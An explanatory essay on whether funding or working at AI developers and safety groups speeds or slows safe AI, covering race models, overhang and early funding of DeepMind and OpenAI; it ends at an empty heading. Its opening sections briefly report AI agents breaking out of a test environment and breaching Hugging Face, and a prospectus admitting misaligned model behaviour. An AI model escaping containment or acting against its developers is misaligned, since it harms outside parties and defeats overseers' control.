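# Does donating to or working at AI research organisations speed up or slow down safe AI development?

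## What counts as supporting an AI research organisation?

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, while nonprofits, universities and government bodies study the dangers of those systems. For about a decade, people who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI have donated to and worked at both kinds of organisation, hoping for a safer outcome. Critics say this support brings dangerous systems sooner and leaves less time to prepare. The question is whether donating to or working at these organisations makes a safe outcome more or less likely.

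"Catastrophe" in this debate usually means that AI systems escape human control, or that someone uses them to kill on a very large scale. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, acknowledged part of this risk in the prospectus for its share sale, which lists 88 risk factors. The first is that Anthropic's models have behaved in misaligned ways (against their developers' intentions) and may take harmful actions that nobody directed, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

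### The organisations

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, named OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic as the leaders in its August 2024 revision. These companies train general-purpose models and sell access to them. They employ safety researchers, but far more of their staff work on making the models more capable or selling them.

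A safety nonprofit studies or tests AI risks without building frontier models for sale. Nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research develop tests for dangerous abilities. Developers sometimes call on outside groups like these. According to TNW, OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to analyse a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke out of a closed test environment and breached Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

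Government institutes do similar work on a public budget. The main examples are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both hire researchers and policy staff, though 80,000 Hours notes that they cannot match company pay.

An organisation can move from one category to another after receiving support. OpenAI was still a nonprofit in 2017, when it received a grant from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that became Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Anthropic was a company from the start, but it has changed a lot since. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* recounts that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led its first funding round of $124 million in 2021, when its stated purpose was to develop systems that people could better understand and control. A year later it had about 40 people and no product on sale.

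### Gifts, investments, labour and endorsement

A donor has no claim to a return, whereas an investor owns part of the organisation and profits if it grows, which can bias the investor's judgement of whether it should grow. Coefficient Giving now makes some investments as well as grants. Manifund, a charitable funding platform, describes an arrangement in which the benefit goes to the Against Malaria Foundation, a health charity, so that Coefficient's funding of AI policy stays independent of any stake in the companies that policy would affect.

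Investing in an AI developer does not always give it money. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company receives nothing for the shares that existing holders sell in the offering. It also receives nothing when investors later trade shares on the exchange. Demand for the shares can still help the company indirectly, since a high price makes it cheaper to raise capital and pay staff in stock, but one small buyer hardly affects the price.

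An ordinary investor who hopes to make Anthropic more careful has little formal power to do so. A single special share gives the company's seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against stockholders' financial interests.

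Labour means working for the organisation, and the role matters as much as the employer. 80,000 Hours distinguishes jobs aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risk (safety research, some governance work and protecting models from theft) from the overwhelming majority of jobs, which it thinks speed up progress towards very powerful AI. The second group includes sales, fundraising and personnel work as well as engineering, because all of these help the company succeed.

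Working at a developer can also lead to donations later. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* that Anthropic's founders have encouraged employees to donate part of their shares and that the company has matched the pledges. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their own, though Mint notes that these pledges are not binding.

Endorsement is the least visible kind of support. It includes recommending an employer to a student, publicly praising a company's safety record, and lending a respected name to an advisory board. It requires little from the person who gives it and can influence where other people work and put their money. The 80,000 Hours guide endorses some jobs at frontier developers and warns against others.

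| | Gift | Investment | Labour | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Rarely a live choice; investors and customers supply the money | Open to the public at Anthropic; OpenAI remains private | Open | Open |
| Safety nonprofit | Open, and the main source of income | None; a nonprofit has no shares to sell | Open | Open |
| Government institute | Unusual; taxpayers supply the money | None | Open, at lower pay | Open, mostly as political backing for its budget |

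The top row changed in November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq. Up to 20% of the offering was set aside for ordinary investors, according to Revell (2026) in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027. Customers also supply far more money than donors ever did. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

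### Tied and untied support

Some donors pay for a specific project, such as testing whether a model will help to build a weapon. Others fund capacity-building, which expands what an organisation can do by adding to its money, staff or standing, without tying the support to one project. For example, FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and others. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes the money as a way to expand both its research and its work bringing people into the field.

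Untied support is harder to judge. A donor who funds a test can later check whether it exists and whether anyone uses it, but the effect of funding growth depends on the organisation's later decisions, including those of managers who have not yet joined. At a safety nonprofit, the main uncertainty is how useful the new staff's work will be. At a frontier developer, it is also uncertain whether the support will help or harm, because the safety team shares offices, computers and a reputation with the teams that build the next model.

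Tying a grant to a project doesn't fully remove this uncertainty. If the organisation would have paid for the project from its general budget anyway, the grant frees that money for something else, so the donor has in effect funded capacity-building.

### Terms of the argument

Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems able to do more. The clearest example is training a larger model on more data with more compute (the computing power used to train and run models). Safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause catastrophic harm, for example by devising a test that reveals whether a model will deceive its operators. Both definitions are based on the purpose of the research, which can differ from its effects. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a way to control models and also made them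 better products.

The counterfactual effect of support is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Suppose a donor gives a nonprofit $1 million, and another funder would otherwise have given it $600,000. The donation leaves the nonprofit $400,000 better off, and the rest of the effect depends on where the other funder's $600,000 goes instead. The same reasoning applies to labour, because a developer that loses one applicant may hire the next.

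Race dynamics are the pressure on competing developers to be less careful so that they don't fall behind. Founders Pledge's *How philanthropists can help slow the race to dangerous AI* gives the example of two nations, one that wants to deploy AI as fast as possible and one that would prefer to test carefully. If the careful nation suspects that its rival is close to deploying, it may drop some of its own tests to keep up, which makes both more likely to release something unsafe. The same can happen between two careful nations if each wrongly believes that the other is rushing. Founders Pledge cites the "missile gap" of the 1950s as a precedent. American experts pressed for a rapid build-up against the Soviet Union, which at the outset had four intercontinental missiles to America's forty or so. The same reasoning applies to companies.

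### A four-part accounting

Support can change the risk of catastrophe in four ways. A simple sum keeps them apart:

**Change in risk = −S + T + L + B**

- **S** is the risk that additional safety work removes.
- **T** is the risk that comes from lost preparation time, because capabilities arrive sooner.
- **L** is the change in risk from a shift in which developer leads. It is negative if a more careful developer pulls ahead and positive if a less careful one does.
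- **B** is the change in risk from different behaviour, either by the organisation itself or by its rivals. It too can have either sign.

Every term is a counterfactual effect, and a negative total means the support made the world safer. T refers to the arrival of dangerous capabilities anywhere, so progress at one company is only a rough guide to it. 80,000 Hours notes that faster work at one developer may speed up others, through racing or leaked ideas, but that developers also compete for the same compute, staff and investment. An engineer who moves between developers speeds up the whole field less than the new employer.

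Three of the terms each multiply a factor that someone could estimate by one that remains a judgement. S is the extra safety work multiplied by the risk that each unit removes. Researcher-years and dollars are easy to count, but nobody has a reliable figure for the risk removed per unit. T is the number of months by which capabilities arrive sooner, multiplied by the risk that each lost month adds. Spending and staff numbers allow a very rough estimate of the months, but the risk per month is a guess, and some people dispute that it is always positive. L is the change in a developer's chance of leading, multiplied by the difference in risk between its leading and its nearest rival's leading. Market share and test results help in estimating the first factor, while the second depends on how far one trusts a company's management.

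It is hard to tell whether one company's safety policy leads others to adopt their own, because the policies are public but the reasons behind them mostly are not. In 2023, Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy (RSP), which requires stronger safeguards for more capable models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced comparable documents within about a year. 80,000 Hours thinks that Anthropic's policy "seems to have influenced" the others. The timing is consistent with that, but the rivals might have written something similar anyway. A written policy also reduces risk only if the company follows it.

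An invented case shows how much the result depends on the guesses. One unit is a one-in-a-billion change in the chance of catastrophe. A grant pays four researchers at a safety nonprofit for a year, and each researcher-year removes 2 units of risk, so S is 8. A developer uses their results to repair a fault in its product, which brings dangerous capabilities forward by a hundredth of a month, or about seven hours. If a lost month adds 300 units of risk, T is 3. The lead does not change, so L is 0. A second developer adopts the researchers' test and becomes slightly more careful, so B is −2. The total is −8 + 3 + 0 − 2 = −7, so the grant reduces the risk.

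If a lost month instead adds 1,200 units, T rises to 12, the total becomes +2, and the same grant does harm. So two people can agree on everything the researchers did and still disagree on whether to fund them.

### The present scale

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. Tetley (2026) cites a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. Google DeepMind's size is harder to isolate because it is part of Alphabet.

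Headcount understates the labour available to these companies. OpenAI says that its research organisation gets 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every human workday. The Tribune reported this figure in *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*, but nobody outside the company appears to have checked it.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion and OpenAI's was $10 billion, though the two have historically calculated revenue differently, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. OpenAI's operating loss that quarter was $10.9 billion, compared with $567 million at Anthropic. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged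 over two months.

Anthropic has also signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, mostly for compute. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion. $10,000 is about one thirteen-millionth of that reserve.

Safety work outside the developers is far smaller, and no official statistics cover it. The running total on the website of Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. Macroscopic Ventures planned to give $100 million this year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20–40 million. Coefficient Giving gave around $1 billion in 2025, but across all its causes. Based on such statements, philanthropic spending on AI safety is roughly between several hundred million dollars and a little over $1 billion a year, excluding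 government budgets. By comparison, Anthropic took in about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter. Founders Pledge estimated that investors were already putting $250 into making AI more powerful in 2023 for every $1 that anyone spent on making it safe.

Much larger sums may come from the wealth that AI companies have created. TNW reports that Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, projects about $40 billion a year in new American giving, but that figure covers every charitable cause and assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a model of future donations, estimates $6.84 billion a year for narrowly defined safety work. Nearly all of that would come from the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and the fortunes of Anthropic's founders, and the model projects that most of this wealth will not become available before 2028.

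## Does faster AI progress make a safe outcome less likely?

Most criticism of support for AI developers assumes that faster progress is dangerous. In the four-part accounting, T stands for that danger. If losing a month adds no risk, T is zero and much of the criticism fails. If faster progress makes the world safer, T changes sign and counts in favour of support.

### Differential technological development

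In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that profitable technologies are difficult to ban. He thought no ban could be completely effective in a world of many independent governments, and that for some technologies a single violation could be fatal. Governments and funders can still influence which technologies come first, so he recommended differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biotechnology, for example, funders would advance vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and delay biological weapons for as long as possible. EA Forum's *Differential progress* notes that he offered differential development as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole.

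Bostrom wanted to delay some technologies, but he wanted superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) to come early. He reasoned that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that superintelligence could help with other threats, for instance by shortening the time between the first self-replicating nanomachines and a defence against them. He thought developing nanotechnology first would help much less, because it would do little to make superintelligence safer.

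Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon applied the idea to AI in 2012. *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive Sum Project* recounts that they proposed "differential intellectual progress", which means prioritising ideas that reduce risk over ideas that increase it. For AI, this means solving safety problems before capability problems. Their version covers mathematics and philosophy as well as technology.

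*Differential technology development* (2022) turned the idea into a principle for governments, companies and philanthropists. It recommends advancing safety, defensive and substitute technologies. In AI, these might be a method that stops a model from deceiving its operators, software that repairs security holes before an attacker's AI finds them, and a narrow medical model that does the job of a riskier general one. The principle is useful only if people can predict a technology's effects and change its timing. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, concludes that both are sometimes possible. Its main precedent is low-emission energy, an easier case than AI, where one technique can advance both safety and capabilities, as RLHF did.

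### Order and date

Suppose that dangerous AI will arrive in ten years and a reliable way to control it in twelve. The world is then exposed for two years. If both arrive five years later, the exposure is still two years. Now suppose that a grant brings the control method forward by three years and, as a side effect, dangerous AI forward by six months. The control method then arrives after nine years and dangerous AI after nine and a half, so the world can control dangerous AI when it arrives, even though it arrives sooner.

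The date still matters when preparation takes a fixed amount of time. For example, a legislature does not pass laws faster because AI companies train models faster. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, makes a similar point about research, using a simple model from Carlsmith. In this model, a developer stays safe only while its "capability frontier", the level of capability it has reached, is inside its "safety range", the levels it can handle safely. Developers that race spend less time at each level, so researchers have learned less by the time the next level arrives. If the gap between two levels falls from 24 months to 12 and researchers work at the same pace, they complete half as much safety work in that gap.

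This argument assumes that safety research doesn't speed up along with capabilities. If AI systems take over part of the safety work, researchers may get more done in 12 months than they once did in 24. People who disagree about acceleration often disagree about this assumption.

### A race between two teams

Competition can also lead developers to use less of the safety knowledge they already have. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between teams. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

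A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In this example, two teams know each other's capabilities. Team A has a capability of 0.9, team B has 0.6, and enmity is 0.6. If A chooses complete safety, its score is −0.1. B can beat that score with a safety level just under 0.7, which is worth almost 0.7 to B. Letting A win is worth only 0.4 to B, so B cuts its precautions, and A must cut its own to stay ahead. The table shows what happens as A lowers its safety level.

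| A's safety | B must go below | Value to B of winning | Value to B of letting A win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

At 0.5, B no longer gains by undercutting A. A wins with a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

The same comparison gives a general formula. If Δ is the gap in capability, e is the enmity and s is A's level of safety, B must cut its own safety to s − Δ to win, and it gets s(1 − e) if it lets A win. These are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can keep complete safety if Δ is at least as large as e. With the gap still at 0.3, an enmity of 1 would raise the chance of disaster to 70%, and an enmity of 0.3 would reduce it to zero.

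Under this formula, the effect of a donation depends on which team receives it. If a donor raises A's capability to 1.0, the gap grows to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 33%. If the donor raises B's to 0.7 instead, the gap shrinks to 0.2 and the chance rises to 67%. If both teams gain 0.1, the gap stays the same and the chance remains 50%. So in this model, narrowing the gap increases the risk, but speeding up both teams equally doesn't change it.

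### More teams, more enmity, more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. A high μ means capability matters more than dropping precautions. The figures below come from their formulas with μ set to 2, so the largest possible difference in capability gives a team twice the advantage of dropping every precaution.

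| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When all teams have full information, adding teams raises the risk because the two strongest tend to be closer in capability. With μ at 2, the average gap between them is 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five. Greater enmity also raises the risk because it makes losing worse for each team.

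Information does harm because a team that knows a rival is close also knows it must cut its precautions to win, while a team that has no such information must choose one safety level for every case.

Extra teams and extra information do not always increase the risk. Open information can be safer than private information when skill matters little and enmity is low. With two teams, μ at 0.5 and enmity at 0.2, the average risk is 35% if every team knows everything and 72% if each team knows only its own capability. Extra teams can reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams then cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to about 1%.

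Racing leaves the teams themselves worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for a team's average payoff in this model. By that formula, two teams at full enmity that know everything would average 0.29 each, compared with 0.5 if both kept complete safety. Both would therefore gain from an agreement to stay safe, if they could enforce it.

### What the racing model leaves out

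The model does not represent time. Each team chooses its level of safety once, so no team does safety research during the race or reacts to a warning sign. The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, that all teams feel the same enmity, and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. It leaves out customers and regulators, who might punish a careless developer.

It is also unclear how many teams to count. A 2020 survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute found 72 programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). Several of the groups behind them dismissed safety concerns, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Far fewer than 72 programmes had the money to reach the frontier.

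Later models change some of these assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), development takes many rounds. Safety precautions use resources and slow players down, but players who skip them risk a setback that wipes out their own gains. This risk gives players a selfish reason to be careful, though a much weaker one if a disaster would harm everyone.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) treats the danger as shared and lets firms agree to slow down. In this model, rivals see a firm's new capabilities only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before anyone responds, which makes breaking the agreement more tempting. Secrecy is therefore harmful here, whereas it often helps in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model. But they also note that secrecy can undermine trust and so make agreements harder to reach. Their result is therefore a poor reason for developers to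 hide their progress if an agreement is possible.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a game against an opponent. They responded to the opponent's earlier choices, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A company's board has more to lose than a player in an experiment, so the effect may differ in size for real companies. Still, the result suggests that a developer's caution depends on its position in the race as well as its attitude to risk.

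### Unused compute

A pause in AI development could make later progress more abrupt. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) describes a pause during which chips and algorithms keep improving, so developers can use all the improvements at once when it ends. These accumulated improvements are called an overhang.

Suppose a training run becomes ten times cheaper during the pause. A developer with the same budget can then jump straight to a model with ten times the effective compute, and society has no chance to learn from the models in between. In an extreme case, the pause lasts until consumer hardware can run a dangerous system, which no government could then control. If this is right, steady progress is safer than a pause followed by a jump.

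The argument applies best to a ban on training that lets chip-making continue. But when a donor or job applicant turns down one developer, that developer grows slightly more slowly while its rivals keep buying and using chips, which leaves little compute idle.

Chip suppliers also build to meet demand, including large orders such as Anthropic's, and would build less if developers planned to train less. Support that helps a developer grow can therefore increase the future supply of compute as well as use up the current supply. The overhang argument was probably stronger in the mid-2010s, when companies used only a small part of the world's computing hardware for AI. Today it is mainly a reason to include hardware in any pause.

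Overhang is one of fourteen ways Bostrom thinks a pause could backfire. Work might also move to less careful countries, for example, or from civilian companies to the military. These risks are reasons for a government to design a pause carefully, but they do not show that anyone should help a developer go faster.

### Time near the dangerous stage

Safety researchers need capable models to study. They cannot learn much about deception from a system that is too weak to deceive anyone.

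In his account of timing, Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. Before that, they have only earlier systems to study and do not know the final design. He expects very fast safety progress for the first weeks or months after AGI arrives and fast progress for about another year. Progress then falls back to roughly its earlier pace for several years before becoming very slow. These durations are his assumptions, and nobody can measure them yet.

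If Bostrom's assumptions are roughly right, it is often best to reach AGI quickly and then pause before releasing it, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, AGI would arrive in five years by default, but the best plan at one level of initial risk is to release it after 1.3 years.

However, speeding up does not guarantee the pause. Suppose that safety work removes one unit of risk a month before AGI exists and four units a month just afterwards. If AGI arrives six months early, researchers lose six months of work that would have removed six units of risk. A three-month pause just after AGI arrives would let them remove twelve. Speeding up is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of that pause by more than 50 percentage points, for instance from 20% to over 70%.

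A careful developer could build a lead and then use it to pause and take extra precautions. Anthropic makes a related argument for its own place at the frontier. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he adds that it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead amounts to a few months. The racing model also suggests that a careful developer that starts behind makes the race closer as it catches up, so the pressure to cut corners grows until it has passed its rival and built a clear lead.

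Governments may also find it easier to act later. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of the philosopher's views, reports that he thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because people closer to the threshold will be able to see the danger in what existing systems do, whereas now they have to extrapolate. His argument depends on gradual progress. If AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly, the first developer to reach that point could pull ahead of the others by many years' worth of progress. In the racing model, a wide gap makes the leader safer, but the prospect of winning such a gap would make everyone race harder beforehand.

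The risk added by each month lost from T therefore changes over time. A donor who sped up the whole field in 2015 may have removed months in which safety researchers could do little. If dangerous systems are close, an engineer who speeds up a leading developer in 2026 removes months in which safety researchers could do more. But early acceleration also left less time to train researchers and build institutions, which take years to produce results.

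### The cost of delay

About 170,000 people die every day while the world waits for superintelligence. Bostrom argues that a successful one could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. He assumes that it would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years, the average lifespan if people's risk of dying stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left.

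He first compares launching at once with never launching. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

That comparison leaves out the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom's next model gives the best delay in years as

**t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]**

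Here p is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The other two terms are yearly death rates, m₀ before superintelligence (1 in 40) and m₁ after it (1 in 1,400). If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. With a starting risk of 20%, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
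| 10% | 8 months |
| 50% | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years |

When safety research is very slow, delaying AI reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and when it is very fast, only a short delay is needed. The best delay is longer if the starting risk is higher. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is over nine years.

These results depend heavily on the death rate. The model assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. With the lower rate, the eight-month delay in the table becomes about eleven years. That is somewhat too long, because the people alive today will die at a rising rate as they age, but a short delay clearly does less harm than the model implies.

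Bostrom also counts only the interests of people alive now. Extinction would prevent all later generations too, and anyone who gives weight to them should accept a longer wait. In 2003 Bostrom showed that very long delays can be worthwhile on this view if they reduce the risk of extinction. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to analyse this view too but set it aside.

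Critics objected to the likely influence of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as well as its assumptions. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, read it as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. On LessWrong, one commenter called the paper's calculation nearly irrelevant to policy but expected people to quote it in support of acceleration anyway. Someone defended the calculation in a reply as one part of a broader moral view. The paper makes no policy recommendation.

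Waiting is risky even for someone who cares mainly about future generations, because another catastrophe could happen first. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder weighs the danger of launching AI against risks that build up every year, such as nuclear war. Waiting makes sense while another year of safety work improves the odds of survival by more than the other risks reduce them. Binder found that humanity could rationally accept an AI risk of a few percent. He warned that selfish actors would accept more, so spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the danger.

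These two views give very different answers. If, as before, the AI risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, and other threats have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, someone who follows Binder's rule would wait nearly thirty years, until the AI risk was down to about 1%. Bostrom's formula for people alive today gives a wait of eight months.

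## What did early donors to AI labs get for their money?

Three of today's frontier developers took early money from people who feared advanced AI. DeepMind and Anthropic sold them shares, while OpenAI accepted gifts. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's first funding round, funded all three. These backers hoped to make the organisations more careful (term B of the accounting), but their money also risked bringing capabilities forward (term T).

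### DeepMind and its ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general-purpose AI. Most investors thought this goal was unrealistic, and several of those who took it seriously also worried about it. Peter Thiel, whose venture fund was an early backer, was also donating to the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk bought shares too. Musk said in 2014 that he wanted to keep an eye on the technology rather than make a return.

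Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, after Musk had failed to arrange a rival bid. As part of the sale, the founders got Google to promise that it would not use their technology for military purposes and that an ethics board would oversee it. Google never disclosed who sat on that board, which reportedly met only once, in 2015. The founders then spent years negotiating for more independence, until Google ended the talks in 2021. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab.

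The early investors made a profit, but the sale ended any say their shares had given them. After that, any influence depended on the promises made to the founders, which outsiders could not enforce or even check.

Without these backers, DeepMind would probably have started later or smaller, because few other people were funding such plans in 2010. They probably had less effect on the field as a whole. Google started Google Brain in 2011, and large companies began to compete for researchers after a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest in 2012. Most of the later growth would therefore have happened anyway. But DeepMind's sale to Google also gave Musk and others a reason to found a competitor.

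### OpenAI's billion-dollar pledge

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit counterweight to Google. Its founders included Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk urged the others to announce $1 billion in funding commitments, and they did.

Most of the pledged money never arrived. TechStory, citing tax filings, reports that OpenAI's nonprofit received $133.2 million in donations from its founding through 2021, and nothing from YC Research, which was on the original list of donors. OpenAI says it received $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk. It also received computing credits and discounts worth $1.8 million from Amazon and at least $50 million each from Microsoft's cloud business and Google, which OpenAI was meant to counterbalance.

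The founders at first thought they could do a lot with modest sums. In a 2016 email that OpenAI later published, Sutskever wrote that powerful ideas come from top people and that large computing clusters "play a less important role". By 2017 they doubted that donations could ever pay for what they wanted to build, according to OpenAI. Musk eventually put the need at "billions per year immediately or forget it", in an email that Fortune (2024) quotes.

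### Open Philanthropy's grant

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, paid at $10 million a year. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general support to build its capacity, together with a partnership (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for more alignment research (work on making AI systems do what their developers intend), analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

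Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, although it thought the money would probably do some good on its own. It wanted to be close to an organisation that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. It believed that safety researchers would increasingly need to work inside such organisations, which could also make safety research more respectable. A funder with a seat on the board could respond to events that nobody could foresee in 2017.

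The funder made this grant much larger than its others in AI safety because it thought that, if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence than any group that worked only on risk. That forecast has held up well, since OpenAI became one of the leading developers. But OpenAI's importance doesn't show that it listened to its donors.

The two organisations had also disagreed about the risks. At its launch, OpenAI emphasised distributing AI as widely as possible, whereas Open Philanthropy thought some breakthroughs might have to stay secret to prevent misuse or accidents. By 2017, Open Philanthropy no longer saw any clear disagreement and considered OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned" with it.

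Open Philanthropy's published case for funding OpenAI has a large gap. Open Philanthropy noted that most of OpenAI's work consisted of advancing AI research, but it didn't estimate how much its money might speed up that work or how much harm this could do.

Open Philanthropy disclosed its personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied heavily on its technical advisers when it identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading candidates. The ties may have made the partnership easier to run, but they also meant that some of its advisers worked for the organisation it was about to fund.

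Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant informally every year and more deeply before any renewal. It would ask whether the partnership had concretely changed OpenAI's activities or changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still among the few leading groups, and how well the two organisations agreed on key issues. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI seemed to be "a significant positive force for reducing potential risks", or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published an answer, and it did not renew the grant.

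### How much the money mattered

In 2017, people on both sides of the argument compared the $30 million with the $1 billion pledge. Later figures make the $30 million look much larger.

| OpenAI's resources as a nonprofit | Amount | The grant as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges at its launch | $1 billion | 3% |
| Cash donations | $137 million | 22% |
| Cash, computing credits and discounts | At least $239 million | At most 13% |

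The grant also came at a difficult time for OpenAI. Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017, and Altman testified in 2026 that OpenAI then had "an extremely short runway of cash". *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a copy of a news feed from the trial, adds that OpenAI tried to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under $50 million. Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, was one of the major donors that year. If it paid the scheduled $10 million, the grant supplied about a fifth of the year's donations.

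How much the grant sped up OpenAI depends on how much other money OpenAI had. Suppose each large experiment costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of a result impressive enough to bring in serious investment. With the $107 million in cash from other donors, OpenAI would have a 66% chance of at least one such result, and the grant would raise this to 75%. If OpenAI had received the other $970 million in pledges, it would almost certainly have had such a result without the grant. The 1% is invented, and investors often pay for smaller signs of progress, but the example shows how the grant could have made more difference because most of the pledged money never arrived.

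OpenAI was already more than a year old when Open Philanthropy made its grant, so hardly anyone thinks it would have failed to start without the money. Without the grant, other donors might have given more, or OpenAI might have run short of money and turned to investors before 2019. If it would have turned to investors earlier, the grant delayed its move into business. OpenAI spent roughly $30 million in 2017, and the grant was worth about a year of operation at that rate, so a delay of several months is plausible, though nobody can check it. It is also plausible that OpenAI would have had to cut back its research, in which case the grant brought capabilities forward a little.

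### Hoffman's objection

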